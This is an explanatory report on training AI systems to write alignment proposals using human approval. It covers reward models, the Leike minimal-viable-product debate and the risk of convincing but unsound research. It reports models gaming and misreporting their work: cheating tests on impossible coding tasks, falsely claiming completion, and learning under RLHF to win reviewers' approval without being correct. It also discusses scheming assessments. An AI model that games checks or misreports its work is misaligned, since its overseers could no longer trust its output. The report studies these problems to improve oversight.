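# Training AI Researchers on Human Approval of Their Alignment Proposals

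## What it means to train an AI researcher on approval

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, and of finding out whether it does. This work has so far depended on a fairly small number of specialists, and AI developers have begun to give parts of it to AI systems. In this report, an AI researcher is an AI system that proposes or carries out research, and a human researcher is a person who does the same work. An alignment proposal is a written plan for making an AI system act as intended, or for testing whether it does.

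To train an AI to write better alignment proposals, a developer needs a way to evaluate them. Arithmetic problems have answers and programs have tests, but a new research plan can't yet be checked in either way, so the natural substitute is expert opinion. Reviewers rate the proposals, and training makes the AI more likely to write the kind they rated highly. Their rating is approval, whether they give it as a score, a choice between two proposals or a list of criteria met. A proposal is sound if it would work as claimed, whatever reviewers think of it, but its soundness affects training only as far as reviewers recognise it.

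### Two proposals for catching a lie

In an invented case that later sections return to, a laboratory asks its AI researcher for a way to detect when a language model is lying. This is hard because, as *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) notes, detecting deception depends on attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, and nobody can observe those directly. The AI researcher returns two proposals.

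Proposal A is a modest plan for detecting when a model lies. Human researchers would teach a small model a few hundred made-up facts, so that they know what it has learned, and then instruct it to deny those facts in half of its conversations. They would train a detector on the model's internal activity to tell the denials from the honest answers. The proposal's closing paragraph lists its limits. The detector might respond only to lying on instruction and miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to, and the first experiment covers only one small model.

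Proposal B is polished. The laboratory would collect fifty thousand answers from a leading model, pay reviewers to mark each one honest or deceptive, and train a detector on the marks. The proposal includes a budget, a timetable and a forecast of 95% accuracy on answers held back from training. But reviewers would mark a lie as honest if they believed it, so the detector would learn what reviewers believe rather than what is true. The accuracy test would not expose this flaw, because the same reviewers would mark the held-back answers. The detector would miss the lies that fool reviewers, which are the ones the laboratory wanted it to catch.

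Reviewers get thirty minutes for the pair, and eight in ten prefer B. That is generous by the standard of real studies. Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers rate AI-written proposals and gave them 90 minutes for five research questions with three proposals each, or six minutes per proposal. An AI researcher with no aim of deceiving anyone could write B simply because plans of that kind look thorough.

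### How a preference becomes training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) dates the use of reward models in training language models to around 2022. The loop starts with the AI researcher writing several different proposals in response to a request. Reviewers then compare the proposals, typically two at a time, and record which they prefer.

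From these choices the developer fits a reward model, a second model that reads a proposal and returns a single number, r, as a prediction of approval. The standard formula ties the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. A score difference of zero gives one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the reviewers' choices as probable as possible under the formula. In the invented case, the probability that a reviewer prefers A is 0.2, so a well-fitted reward model scores B about 1.39 higher than A, whether or not the eight reviewers were right.

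This is the Bradley–Terry model, and as Liu and colleagues point out, it constrains only the differences between scores. A developer could add ten to every score without worsening the fit, so no particular score means that a proposal is sound. If every proposal in a batch is unsound, the reward model still ranks them, and training still favours the highest-ranked one.

Developers use a reward model because reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than people can supply. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write short stories and another to write plans for alignment experiments. Training directly on an expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 rated samples. Human reviewers spending six minutes on each sample would need 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work for one person. When a reward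 model takes their place, the AI researcher writes new proposals, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Many algorithms do this by comparing each proposal's score with the scores of others written for the same request. The cycle then repeats, usually without a reviewer reading most of the proposals.

Most developers also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each proposal that the trained system now writes, one takes the ratio of its present probability to its probability under the starting model; the KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained system produces text that the starting model would hardly ever have written. The developer then maximises

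average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the price of drifting. The reason for the penalty is that the reward model has seen only proposals of the kind the starting model writes, and its predictions deserve less trust the further the new ones depart from them. The penalty is common without being universal: Ye and Benton used none in their creative-writing runs. It also carries no information about soundness. If the starting model already writes plans like B fairly often, the AI researcher can write them more often still at little cost in KL divergence.

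### Three quantities and the gaps between them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that people often lump together as "the reward" when they discuss such training. True quality is what the developer wants, which for an alignment proposal means soundness. Human approval is the judgment individual reviewers give in the time they have. The training reward is the automatic stand-in for approval that the algorithm maximises. In the invented case, A has higher true quality, but B gets more approval and a higher training reward.

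If all three are put on one scale, the total error splits into two parts:

reward − quality = (approval − quality) + (reward − approval)

The first bracket is the gap between quality and approval, and B falls into it. The second is the gap between approval and the training reward, which arises when the reward model mispredicts what reviewers would say. Suppose the reward model gives higher scores to proposals with budget tables, because the better proposals in its training data happened to contain them. The AI researcher will soon fill its proposals with unnecessary budget tables. Wen and colleagues regard such visible failures as less harmful, since people who recognise a bad output can reject it. That protection doesn't work against B, because the reviewers who would have to reject it approve of it.

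Developers can improve a reward model by collecting more comparisons, using a larger model or gathering fresh ratings as the proposals change. These methods bring the training reward closer to approval, but they don't bring approval closer to quality, because the data don't record true quality. Even a perfect reward model would score B above A by exactly the reviewers' margin. Adding reviewers reduces random error, such as one person misreading a paragraph, because slips in different directions cancel out. It doesn't correct an error that most reviewers share, so asking a thousand people instead of ten would only give a more precise estimate of the eight in ten who prefer B.

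An experiment on programming comes close to isolating the effect of training on approval. Wen and colleagues found that their reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests when judging a program, so they set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the official set, and to 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with a reviewer's judgment at 0.59, almost as closely as two reviewers' judgments correlated with each other (0.63). Even though the reward tracked approval this closely, training on it barely raised the share of programs that were correct, while reviewers approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often. The reviewers were ten students with ten minutes per program, and the model was small by present standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings.

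Researchers disagree about which gap matters more for alignment research. Ye and Benton assume that human experts can still judge the work well but are too few and too slow, in which case the task is to make a small number of good ratings cover many proposals. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ratings themselves are wrong on important parts of alignment research. If so, extending them to more proposals would spread the errors. The answer depends largely on whether checking a proposal is easier than producing one, which is also disputed.

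### Why alignment proposals are a hard case

Expert opinion guides research in every field, and experts are often wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced physicists to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show how science ordinarily corrects poor judgment. Someone builds on the mistaken idea, the results contradict it, and the field revises its view.

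Alignment research lacks a safe version of that correction. Developers need to know whether a powerful system will take harmful actions once it has the opportunity, but they cannot responsibly find out by deploying it and waiting for harm. Researchers trying to make models more capable can change the training, run a benchmark and know the same week whether the change helped. Alignment researchers have to measure substitutes. They run honesty tests, build small models with deliberate faults and inspect internal activity, and then somebody has to judge how much the results show about the powerful system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one that lacks clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

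Their own illustration is similar to the invented case. The true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. An easier task to train on is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. An AI researcher might become excellent at the easier task and learn a great deal about how models behave, but if the existing tests do not reliably measure honesty, its skill is in predicting flawed tests. Proposal B has the same defect, with reviewers' marks in place of the honesty tests.

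Bowkis and colleagues add that optimisation makes the remaining errors harder to find. If reviewers recognise four flaws in five, training on their approval discourages those four but does nothing to discourage the fifth, or even favours it where it makes a proposal look better, as in B. The average proposal may well improve, but a growing share of the remaining flaws are ones that reviewers miss, so a favourable review is weaker evidence that a proposal is sound than it was before training.

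The claim that human approval "does not indicate correctness" on such tasks is stronger than the argument requires. Competent reviewers reject a lot of nonsense, and if they catch four flaws in five, their approval is informative. The argument does establish that we can't assume approval remains as informative once a system has trained on it.

Some alignment work avoids the problem because people have already built a good benchmark for the failure it addresses, so a score can show whether a remedy works. Sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to what the reader believes or wants to hear rather than to what is true, is one such failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* covers only failures of this kind for that reason. The paper lists finding out what a model knows but does not reveal among the hard-to-supervise tasks, and a general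 lie detector would have to do much the same thing.

### What developers do at present

General assistants, trained partly on human feedback, now do alignment research. Chen and colleagues set up agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that propose a training method, write it up as a short paper, apply it to a small model and send the result to a separate evaluator. The agents keep or drop methods based on benchmark scores, not reviewers' opinions. The agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also tried to raise a numerical score, in their case by training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reported that these agents closed 97% of the performance gap that defines the problem, compared with 23% for the human baseline. In both projects, human approval may have shaped the assistant during its earlier general training, but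 it was not used as a reward for the research.

The alignment half of Ye and Benton's study comes closest to the loop described above. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment on a given alignment proposal, using about 300 real proposals from two research fellowships. The grader scored each plan from 0 to 100, where 50 represented the plan a median alignment researcher might write, and training directly on these scores raised them by 18 points. However, the grader was Claude Opus 4.5 playing the role of the human expert. Because the study treats that expert's score as the truth, it can measure how far a substitute reward departs from the expert's judgment, but not how far the expert's judgment departs from sound judgment.

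*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describe systems trained on ratings of research ideas or plans in general. Baig and colleagues have the human ratings of safety proposals that such training would need, but used them to test how well models judge proposals. A search found no published system trained specifically on human approval of alignment proposals, though a laboratory could have trained one without publishing it.

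Much of the evidence on this kind of training therefore comes from related tasks with known answers, such as answering questions about a long text or writing short programs. Experimenters need those answers to measure how far approval has diverged from quality. The programming result above is good evidence that training on approval can raise approval while quality stays the same. It does not show how large the gap would be for alignment proposals, which reviewers cannot test by running them for ten minutes. For the most important claims in those proposals, nobody yet has correct answers to compare with the ratings.

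## Whether reviewers can tell a sound proposal from a convincing one

Approval indicates quality only if reviewers can recognise sound alignment research. Jan Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) is an influential argument that they can. Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, took his title from the business term for the simplest version of a product that customers can already use. His version is an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up alignment research and help align its more capable successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more ideas in parallel.

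The plan depends on the premise that "evaluation is often easier than generation". Leike finds it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one. He asks what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of 1,000,000. If reviewers can pick out the good ones, a laboratory short of talented people can make progress by using more computing power, and RLHF and similar methods might be enough to train the system.

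The premise that evaluating work is easier than producing it has exceptions. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike extended the premise to academic research in general, including alignment, and his exchange with the audience turned up several of them. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. A listener pointed out that digital signatures are the reverse, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Reviewing a written proposal is more like checking a handwritten signature than a digital one.

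Leike also argues that if humans can't evaluate alignment proposals, that will obstruct the adoption of human researchers' proposals too. On this view, AI-written research poses no special problem, and anyone who thinks reviewing it is hopeless should be equally pessimistic about the whole field.

### Counting the convincing proposals

The post drew a long discussion on the forum LessWrong, under the title *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*. An early commenter objected that rewarding proposals for looking promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful when people aim at it.

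Another commenter put rough numbers on the worry. There are 2^10000 strings of 10,000 bits, each about as long as two hundred words of plain text. Perhaps 2^1000 of them are coherent English. Of those, suppose 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 are correct and would lead to an aligned AI. The chance that a randomly chosen promising proposal is correct is then

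2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100

or less than one in 10^30. It is convenient to count in bits of selection, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Narrowing all possible strings down to the promising ones takes 9,800 bits, and getting from there to the correct ones takes 100 more. Further selection for appearance supplies none of these, because every remaining candidate already looks promising, and the argument takes for granted that looking even better has nothing to do with being correct. Leike's best of a million amounts to just under 20 bits. Even if all 20 somehow went towards correctness, 80 would still be missing.

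The commenter made up the numbers to show the structure of the problem, and thought the missing bits could plausibly come from somewhere. A later comment made the same argument without numbers, starting from the set of all ten-page documents that a reviewer would consider good alignment proposals. Requiring that a document also be good adds a complicated constraint, and in so large a space each such constraint shrinks the set exponentially. Documents that look good must therefore vastly outnumber those that are also good.

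The obvious reply is that the counting argument applies equally to human authors. Nearly all the documents a person could write that look like good alignment work would be persuasive and wrong, yet human researchers sometimes produce good work. They don't pick documents at random, and neither does a language model trained on human writing. A second objection in the same reply was that the argument's conclusion stays the same for any reviewer who isn't nearly perfect, although skill at evaluation should determine whether delegating the work is easier than doing it. The other side agreed that this was the crux.

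A developer cannot use the count to predict how often an approved proposal will be wrong. But it shows that a reviewer's approval adds only as much information as the reviewer can detect, and that the rest has to come from whatever produced the proposal.

### Why the author matters as much as the review

A little arithmetic makes the division of labour clearer. Let p be the share of an AI researcher's proposals that are sound, s the share of sound proposals that reviewers approve, and f the share of unsound ones that they approve. Then

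share of approved proposals that are sound = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose one proposal in ten is sound, and reviewers approve 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. About 31% of approved proposals are then sound. Suppose training on approval doubles the share of sound proposals to 20%, but also makes the unsound ones persuasive enough that reviewers approve 60% of them. The share of approved proposals that are sound then falls to 25%, even though the system produces sound proposals more often.

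Leike's comment in the discussion thread concerns s and f. He describes a strong form of his premise, in which reviewers can tell all good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. He cares much more about precision, the share of approved proposals that are sound, than about recall, the share of sound proposals that reviewers approve. A laboratory can make up for poor recall by generating more proposals. In the example above, very strict reviewers might approve only 5% of sound proposals and 0.1% of unsound ones. If one proposal in ten is sound, 85% of the approved ones would be sound, but the laboratory would have to generate 200 proposals for every sound one approved.

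Leike writes that if the strong form held, RLHF should in principle be enough for his minimal viable product. He thinks the strong form is probably false, though perhaps not for the first systems that do useful alignment research, and he puts more hope in reviewers who have AI assistance. So even Leike, who wrote the plan, does not expect approval from unaided reviewers to be enough.

The other quantity, p, depends on the author, and human researchers have an advantage that Leike's converse doesn't account for. Their proposals may contain honest mistakes, as one commenter noted, but nobody has selected those proposals for looking secure while being insecure. Another commenter pointed out that people can observe some of the thinking behind their own proposals and trust the process as well as the product. A colleague who explains that thinking in detail gives others some of the same assurance,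 since it is harder for a person to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. But an AI system may reason so differently from us that it can produce a plausible human-looking explanation more easily than it can reason that way from the start.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives the example of an employer whose code review might catch every innocent bug but miss the ones an employee has deliberately hidden. The review is still good enough if the employer has reason to believe that the employee isn't hiding bugs. Similarly, a detective believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would find it hard to invent one. The same alibi would be weaker evidence if it came from a much more capable liar.

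A reviewer's past success with human-written proposals doesn't carry over to a system trained on approval, because the reviewer was relying on the author's good faith, probably without noticing. One commenter suggested avoiding the problem by training a model to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for favourable ratings. Its proposals would then be about as trustworthy as the literature it imitates, at least with respect to the pressure to win approval. This leaves open how much the model could improve on that literature.

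### What a longer review can find

A participant in the thread conceded that fooling reviewers is easier than doing good work when the review is short. In a long review, where equally well-informed critics point out holes, good work rapidly becomes the easier way to win approval, although how rapidly depends on the kind of work. Someone else tried to express this in terms of the count, imagining the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as the reviewer. Their guesses assume that a person can always find the truth eventually. With the number of correct proposals held at 2^100, the guesses imply the following.

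| Length of review | Proposals that still look promising | Chance that a random one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| A rating in a training loop | 2^300 | 2^−200 |
| A day | 2^250 | 2^−150 |
| A month | 2^200 | 2^−100 |
| Five years | 2^150 | 2^−50 |

These figures are not estimates, but they show that if review is the only filter, a longer review can remove an enormous number of bad proposals and still leave far more bad ones than good.

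A sceptical commenter thought people would accept alignment proposals too readily, because informal arguments often convince them while hiding a flaw. Formalising the argument is of limited help, since somebody still has to argue informally that the formal concepts match the ones we care about. And if reviewers learn to distrust their first impression and keep searching for flaws, it is unclear how they would know when to stop and run the system. The commenter cited the history of philosophy and of cryptography as evidence.

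One reply to the cryptography example was that recognising a good cipher is plainly easier than designing one, and recognising an attack is easier than inventing it, even though people often make mistakes. The sceptic answered with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that experts widely consider secure, though nobody has proved that it is. Before anyone could judge a cipher like AES, cryptographers had to discover the attacks it must withstand, such as differential cryptanalysis, which studies how changes to a message alter the encrypted text. The sceptic guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning what a good cipher is.

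Both sides have a point, because they are considering different kinds of work. Checking a new design is easy once a field knows what to check, but learning what to check can be the larger part of the work, and one reviewer cannot do it in an afternoon. Alignment research is a young field with few established checks, so a short review of a proposal draws on much less accumulated knowledge than a short review of a cipher. The sceptic added that cryptography is the easier of the two subjects and that philosophy may be a better comparison.

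### How errors survive when nothing is trying to deceive

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, give the fullest version of the pessimistic case. They consider a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps human researchers study the next. The programme ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is favourable, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

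Bowkis and colleagues consider how such a programme could fail when no agent is scheming and the research looks compelling, but the assessment is wrong. They set aside the possibilities that a scheming agent sabotages the programme or that nobody finds a way to align the next generation. A developer who knows that the alignment problem remains unsolved can at least decide not to deploy, whereas a developer misled by a wrong assessment deploys with confidence.

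An AI trained on approval can produce convincing but unsound proposals without intending to deceive anyone. The training doesn't correct flaws that reviewers miss, and other reviewers with the same weaknesses will miss them again when they check the finished work. A perfect test for scheming would not help, because these flaws don't come from scheming.

Human researchers also write to satisfy referees and funders, so this pressure is partly a matter of degree. But Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones. Some will be errors no person would make. Their example is a research agent that saves a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers would be unlikely to look for this mistake because a human researcher would be unlikely to make it. Models can also recognise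 who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could work out a test's purpose from details a reviewer wouldn't think to check.

The authors expect the problem to grow as agents become more capable. More capable agents can design more elaborate experiments, and they may eventually support a proposal with concepts that human reviewers cannot follow. They also produce more work, so reviewers have less time for each piece. Human researchers now choose the measure of success, such as the share of a performance gap that a method closes, and agents try to score well on it. Once agents choose the measures as well, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

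Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own documents as evidence that current systems already submit bad work as good. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that systems often submit something else when they have no sound answer. They are weaker evidence about undetected errors, because these failures were detected. Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers will miss more errors in AI research than in human research, but they report no experiment that compares the two.

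### When every paper is right and the conclusion is wrong

Even if reviewers judged every individual proposal perfectly, assessing safety would still be difficult, because an assessment combines many results whose uncertainties are connected. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each offering evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, that all assume the same theory of how AI agents come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten fail.

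The effect can be large. Suppose the probability of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would lower the probability to about 0.1%. But suppose there is still a 10% chance that the theory they share is false, in which case the papers are no evidence and the probability is still 50%. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. This is about fifty times higher than if the papers were independent, even though each paper's report of its experiment is correct.

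Pieces of evidence may be connected because the agents behind them share weights, training data and a reward model, and so inherit the same biases. Reviewers also share biases, and research groups share methods. Some connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others only appear when something changes. Selecting a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but it would require trusting whoever selected them. Safety engineers have tools for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which may help with the known connections. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that debate between AI systems, or splitting a judgment into smaller ones, would solve the problem in its present form.

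Human researchers who know that some AI-written work is wrong, but can't tell which parts, could protect themselves by discounting it, letting each paper change their minds less than a human-written paper would. The main harm would then be wasted effort, since a laboratory would read thousands of papers and learn little. I think researchers are more likely to do this than to believe everything they read, but discounting protects them less than it seems to. They need some idea of the error rate to choose the right discount, and moderately discounting each of ten papers doesn't correct for a false assumption that all ten share.

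Leike warns against relying on an error rate learned from today's models, where mistakes are easier to see. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, his later defence of the plan, he notes that success on the "easy mode" of current systems could still be followed by failure on harder ones.

### Research that experiment or proof can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful, largely because he distinguishes kinds of alignment research by how people can evaluate them. In what he calls "number go up" domains, everyone can use a precise measure to see whether a result is an improvement. In normal science, people ask looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and which hypothesis fits the data, but they can check their answers with further experiments or formal methods such as proof. In conceptual research, they can't do either in time, so they have to judge the work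 by thinking and arguing about it.

Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how it can be checked rather than the kind of thinking it involves. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. His standard examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements persist for a very long time.

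Carlsmith counts much alignment research as normal science, including experiments showing that a model trained on insecure code becomes misaligned in other ways, and studies of whether auditors can discover a hidden objective in a language model. Such work has advantages that biology and neuroscience lack, because researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals and repeat experiments at computer speed. He therefore expects it to be about as hard to evaluate as other sciences, which have a good record. Companies also want to automate those sciences, so they have a commercial reason to work on the same evaluation problems, though he worries that the solutions may arrive too late.

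The conceptual part of alignment research includes proposals that nobody can test yet, descriptions of how an AI system might become dangerous, and the safety case that combines the evidence. Carlsmith expects this part to be harder to automate safely. He asks only that review be good enough to obtain work at the level of top human experts, which is a lower standard than truth. That standard may be achievable, since philosophers often agree on which papers are good while disagreeing about the answers. But alignment researchers disagree even about which existing work is good, so who counts as a top expert depends on whom one asks.

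Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using a great deal of it to improve the evaluation of the rest. Bowkis and colleagues would object that the two are hard to separate, because even when an experiment on a small model is easy to check, someone has to judge what it shows about a powerful one. They also point out that repeated testing corrects errors less effectively in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify with confidence, than in physics. Carlsmith accepts that experiments need interpretation, but expects rival interpretations to yield predictions that researchers can test. The remaining disagreement is about how often researchers will be able to test those predictions before a developer has to rely on the answer.

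### Judging a particular proposal

A developer should therefore sort claims rather than whole proposals, because most alignment proposals contain some claims that an experiment or proof can settle and some that depend on judgment. The developer can list the claims that a proposal needs in order to work and ask how each one would be found out if it were false. If somebody can safely run a test that would reveal the error, reviewers only need to establish that the test is a good one, but their approval is the only check on a claim when the developer is relying on them to notice the error.

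| Kind of claim | Can approval stand for quality? | What more review time does |
|---|---|---|
| A method improves the score on an accepted benchmark | Unnecessary, since the score decides | Helps reviewers judge whether the benchmark fits |
| A theorem follows from its assumptions | Yes, after a competent check of the proof | Catches gaps in long proofs |
| An experiment with known answers is well designed | Usually | Catches confounds and faulty controls |
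| A result on a small model applies to a powerful one | No, only as a filter for bad arguments | Sharpens the objections but rarely settles them |
| A body of evidence shows that a system is safe | No | Reveals some shared assumptions, and may miss others |

In the invented case, a reviewer who spent a day on proposal B and asked where the marks of honesty came from would probably find its flaw without any new science, and the eight-in-ten preference for B might well reverse. Proposal A's main uncertainty is whether a detector trained on instructed lies also catches uninstructed ones. Reading can't settle that, so a small experiment would be more useful than a second day spent on the proposal.

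A laboratory can measure how much time matters for its own reviewers by giving one group thirty minutes per proposal and another a week with informed critics, then comparing the ratings. If the ratings often differ, the thirty-minute ones are a poor basis for training. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both groups may have missed the same flaws. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in conceptual work. Doing this with proposals would show what share of the planted mistakes each group catches. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert can't, so that the expert's answer can be treated as correct. Neither method tests whether reviewers catch flaws that no expert has thought of.

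The developer can then compare the results with the ratio of approval rates that the formula above requires. If one proposal in ten is sound and the developer wants nine in ten approved proposals to be sound, reviewers must be 81 times as likely to approve a sound proposal as an unsound one. The developer has to measure this ratio on proposals from the trained system, since training changes which mistakes reviewers see.

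Such long reviews take far too much time to use throughout training. At a day per proposal, the 100,000 or so ratings mentioned earlier would take one person about 400 years. If a developer finds that only day-long reviews are good enough, they can collect just a few hundred and have to find a way to use them to guide the rest of the ratings.

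## Turning reviewers' judgments into a reward

A training algorithm needs a score for every proposal the AI researcher writes, but careful reviewers can rate only a few hundred. A developer must decide who the reviewers are, how long they spend on each proposal, what form their judgments take and whether a model grades in their place. Every option lets some errors through, and training will favour the proposals that score higher because of them.

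### Who rates, and for how long

Specialists in a proposal's topic know which ideas have already failed, but they are few and tend to share their field's assumptions. A wider group of researchers can rate many more proposals, though each must take more of the content on trust. A developer can also rely on one respected researcher, whose ratings will be fairly consistent but whose blind spots nobody else corrects.

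The choice matters more when people disagree more. Gu and colleagues had two PhD researchers rate the same 2,000 research ideas on a scale from −2 to 2, and fitted a separate reward model to each person's ratings. On new ideas, the first researcher's model ordered 76.6% of pairs the way that researcher had, and the second researcher's model ordered 74.7% of the same pairs that way. When the models were tested against the second researcher's ratings, that researcher's own model scored 80.0% and the first researcher's model scored 74.6%. The two researchers' tastes therefore overlapped a great deal.

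Replacing human raters with language models made a bigger difference. Gu and colleagues also collected ratings from three commercial models and fitted reward models to them. These reward models correctly ordered 54% to 67% of the first researcher's pairs and 46% to 62% of the second's, compared with about 50% for guessing. The shortfall may be partly because their inputs also included a literature review, unlike those of the reward models fitted to human ratings.

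Reviewers who spend more time on each proposal can read more closely but cover fewer proposals. Baig and colleagues' reviewers had about six minutes for each one. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues at Meta gave reviewers 45 minutes to compare two research plans and check both against a list of criteria, so 300 reviews took 225 hours. Paying reviewers for more time does not guarantee that they spend it reading. During a pilot, Goel and colleagues caught one reviewer using a language model to do the task. They then hid instructions in white text in the guidelines so that they could detect anyone who pasted the document into a chatbot.

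### Scores, pairs and criteria

Scores let a reviewer mark a whole batch of proposals as bad. But people use scales differently, and a difference that matters can look small. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts gave one model's plans an average of 7.31 out of 10 and another's 7.89, yet they preferred the second model's plan in 70% of comparisons.

Comparing pairs removes the problem of strict and lenient reviewers, because the same person judges both proposals. But the data contain no absolute standard, as the Bradley–Terry formula showed, and no reasons for the reviewers' choices. One reviewer may prefer proposal B for its method and another for its budget table, and the reward model receives the same information from both.

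A rubric, a list of criteria that a reviewer checks one at a time, records the reasons for the reviewer's judgment. It also makes reviewers look for listed flaws that they would otherwise miss. But an AI researcher can learn to mention everything on the list without doing any of it well.

Rewarding a proposal for the share of criteria it meets can also favor a useless proposal. Suppose the laboratory in the invented case writes ten criteria for a lie-detection proposal, and one is that the labels of honesty must not depend on reviewers who could be fooled. Proposal A meets that criterion and six others, so its reward is 0.7. Proposal B meets every criterion except that one and gets 0.9, even though failing it makes B useless. The laboratory could give zero reward to any proposal that fails an essential criterion, but it would have to know in advance which criteria are essential.

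### Criteria taken from published papers

Writing a rubric for every research problem takes expert time too. Goel and colleagues avoided most of that work by having language models extract the problems and rubrics from published papers. Llama-4-Maverick described up to three problems that each paper's authors had faced, and wrote a research goal, 15 candidate criteria and a reference solution for each problem. Claude-4-Sonnet then cut the criteria to ten and picked the best problem from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals for machine learning, all from papers accepted at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR.

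One of these goals was to design a system that rewrites software tools' documentation so that language models can use the tools better. Some of the criteria for this goal repeated requirements stated in it, such as full automation. Others covered things it didn't mention, such as a criterion requiring the system to decide when to stop revising by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation.

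Criteria of this second kind can teach an AI researcher something the paper's authors had to discover, but they can also penalise a good plan that solves the same problem differently. Human experts later rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

The AI researcher was Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and its grader was a copy of it that stayed unchanged during training. The grader received the criteria and the reference solution, while the AI researcher received only the goal. Leike's premise that evaluation is easier than generation therefore holds here by design, since checking a plan against criteria and a reference solution is easier than writing the plan.

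For each criterion, the grader found the relevant part of the plan and listed which of seven general guidelines it broke. These covered vagueness, overlooked flaws, weak justification and unnecessary cost, among other things. A criterion counted as satisfied only if the list was empty. Small models turned out to be lenient graders, so Goel and colleagues told theirs to list the plan's weaknesses first. The reward was then

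satisfied criteria / all criteria − format penalty

The penalty was 1 if a plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the markers separating it from the model's preliminary reasoning, and 0 otherwise. Since the first term is never more than 1, a penalized plan could score at most zero. The word limit did not apply to the preliminary reasoning. The researchers added it because plans grew much longer in early runs. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion, and language models acting as judges tend to favour long answers. The limit stops plans from growing, but an AI researcher can still fill the 750 words with material that impresses the grader.

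The researchers tested which parts of the method contributed by training a smaller model with 4 billion parameters. Its plans satisfied 12.0% of criteria before training and 29.7% afterwards, as graded by Claude-4-Sonnet. Removing the criteria specific to each paper lowered the trained model's score to 20.9%, and removing the general guidelines lowered it to 19.8%. Adding a KL penalty also lowered the score, from 29.7% to 23.3%. The researchers therefore trained without the penalty, after reading samples and finding no obvious exploitation of the grader.

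They also trained the small model to imitate the reference solutions, and the share of satisfied criteria fell to 3.4%. The model copied the style of the solutions but ignored explicit requirements. This result is relevant to the suggestion in the LessWrong discussion that a model should imitate good research instead of learning from ratings, but it isn't a fair test because the solutions were vague summaries written by Llama-4-Maverick. A model trained on the papers themselves might have done better.

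### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans the model wrote before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals. They judged overall quality by how useful the plan would be to an average graduate student carrying it out, and then answered narrower questions.

| Question | Comparisons won by the trained model |
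|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigates the question more thoroughly and robustly? | 72.5% |
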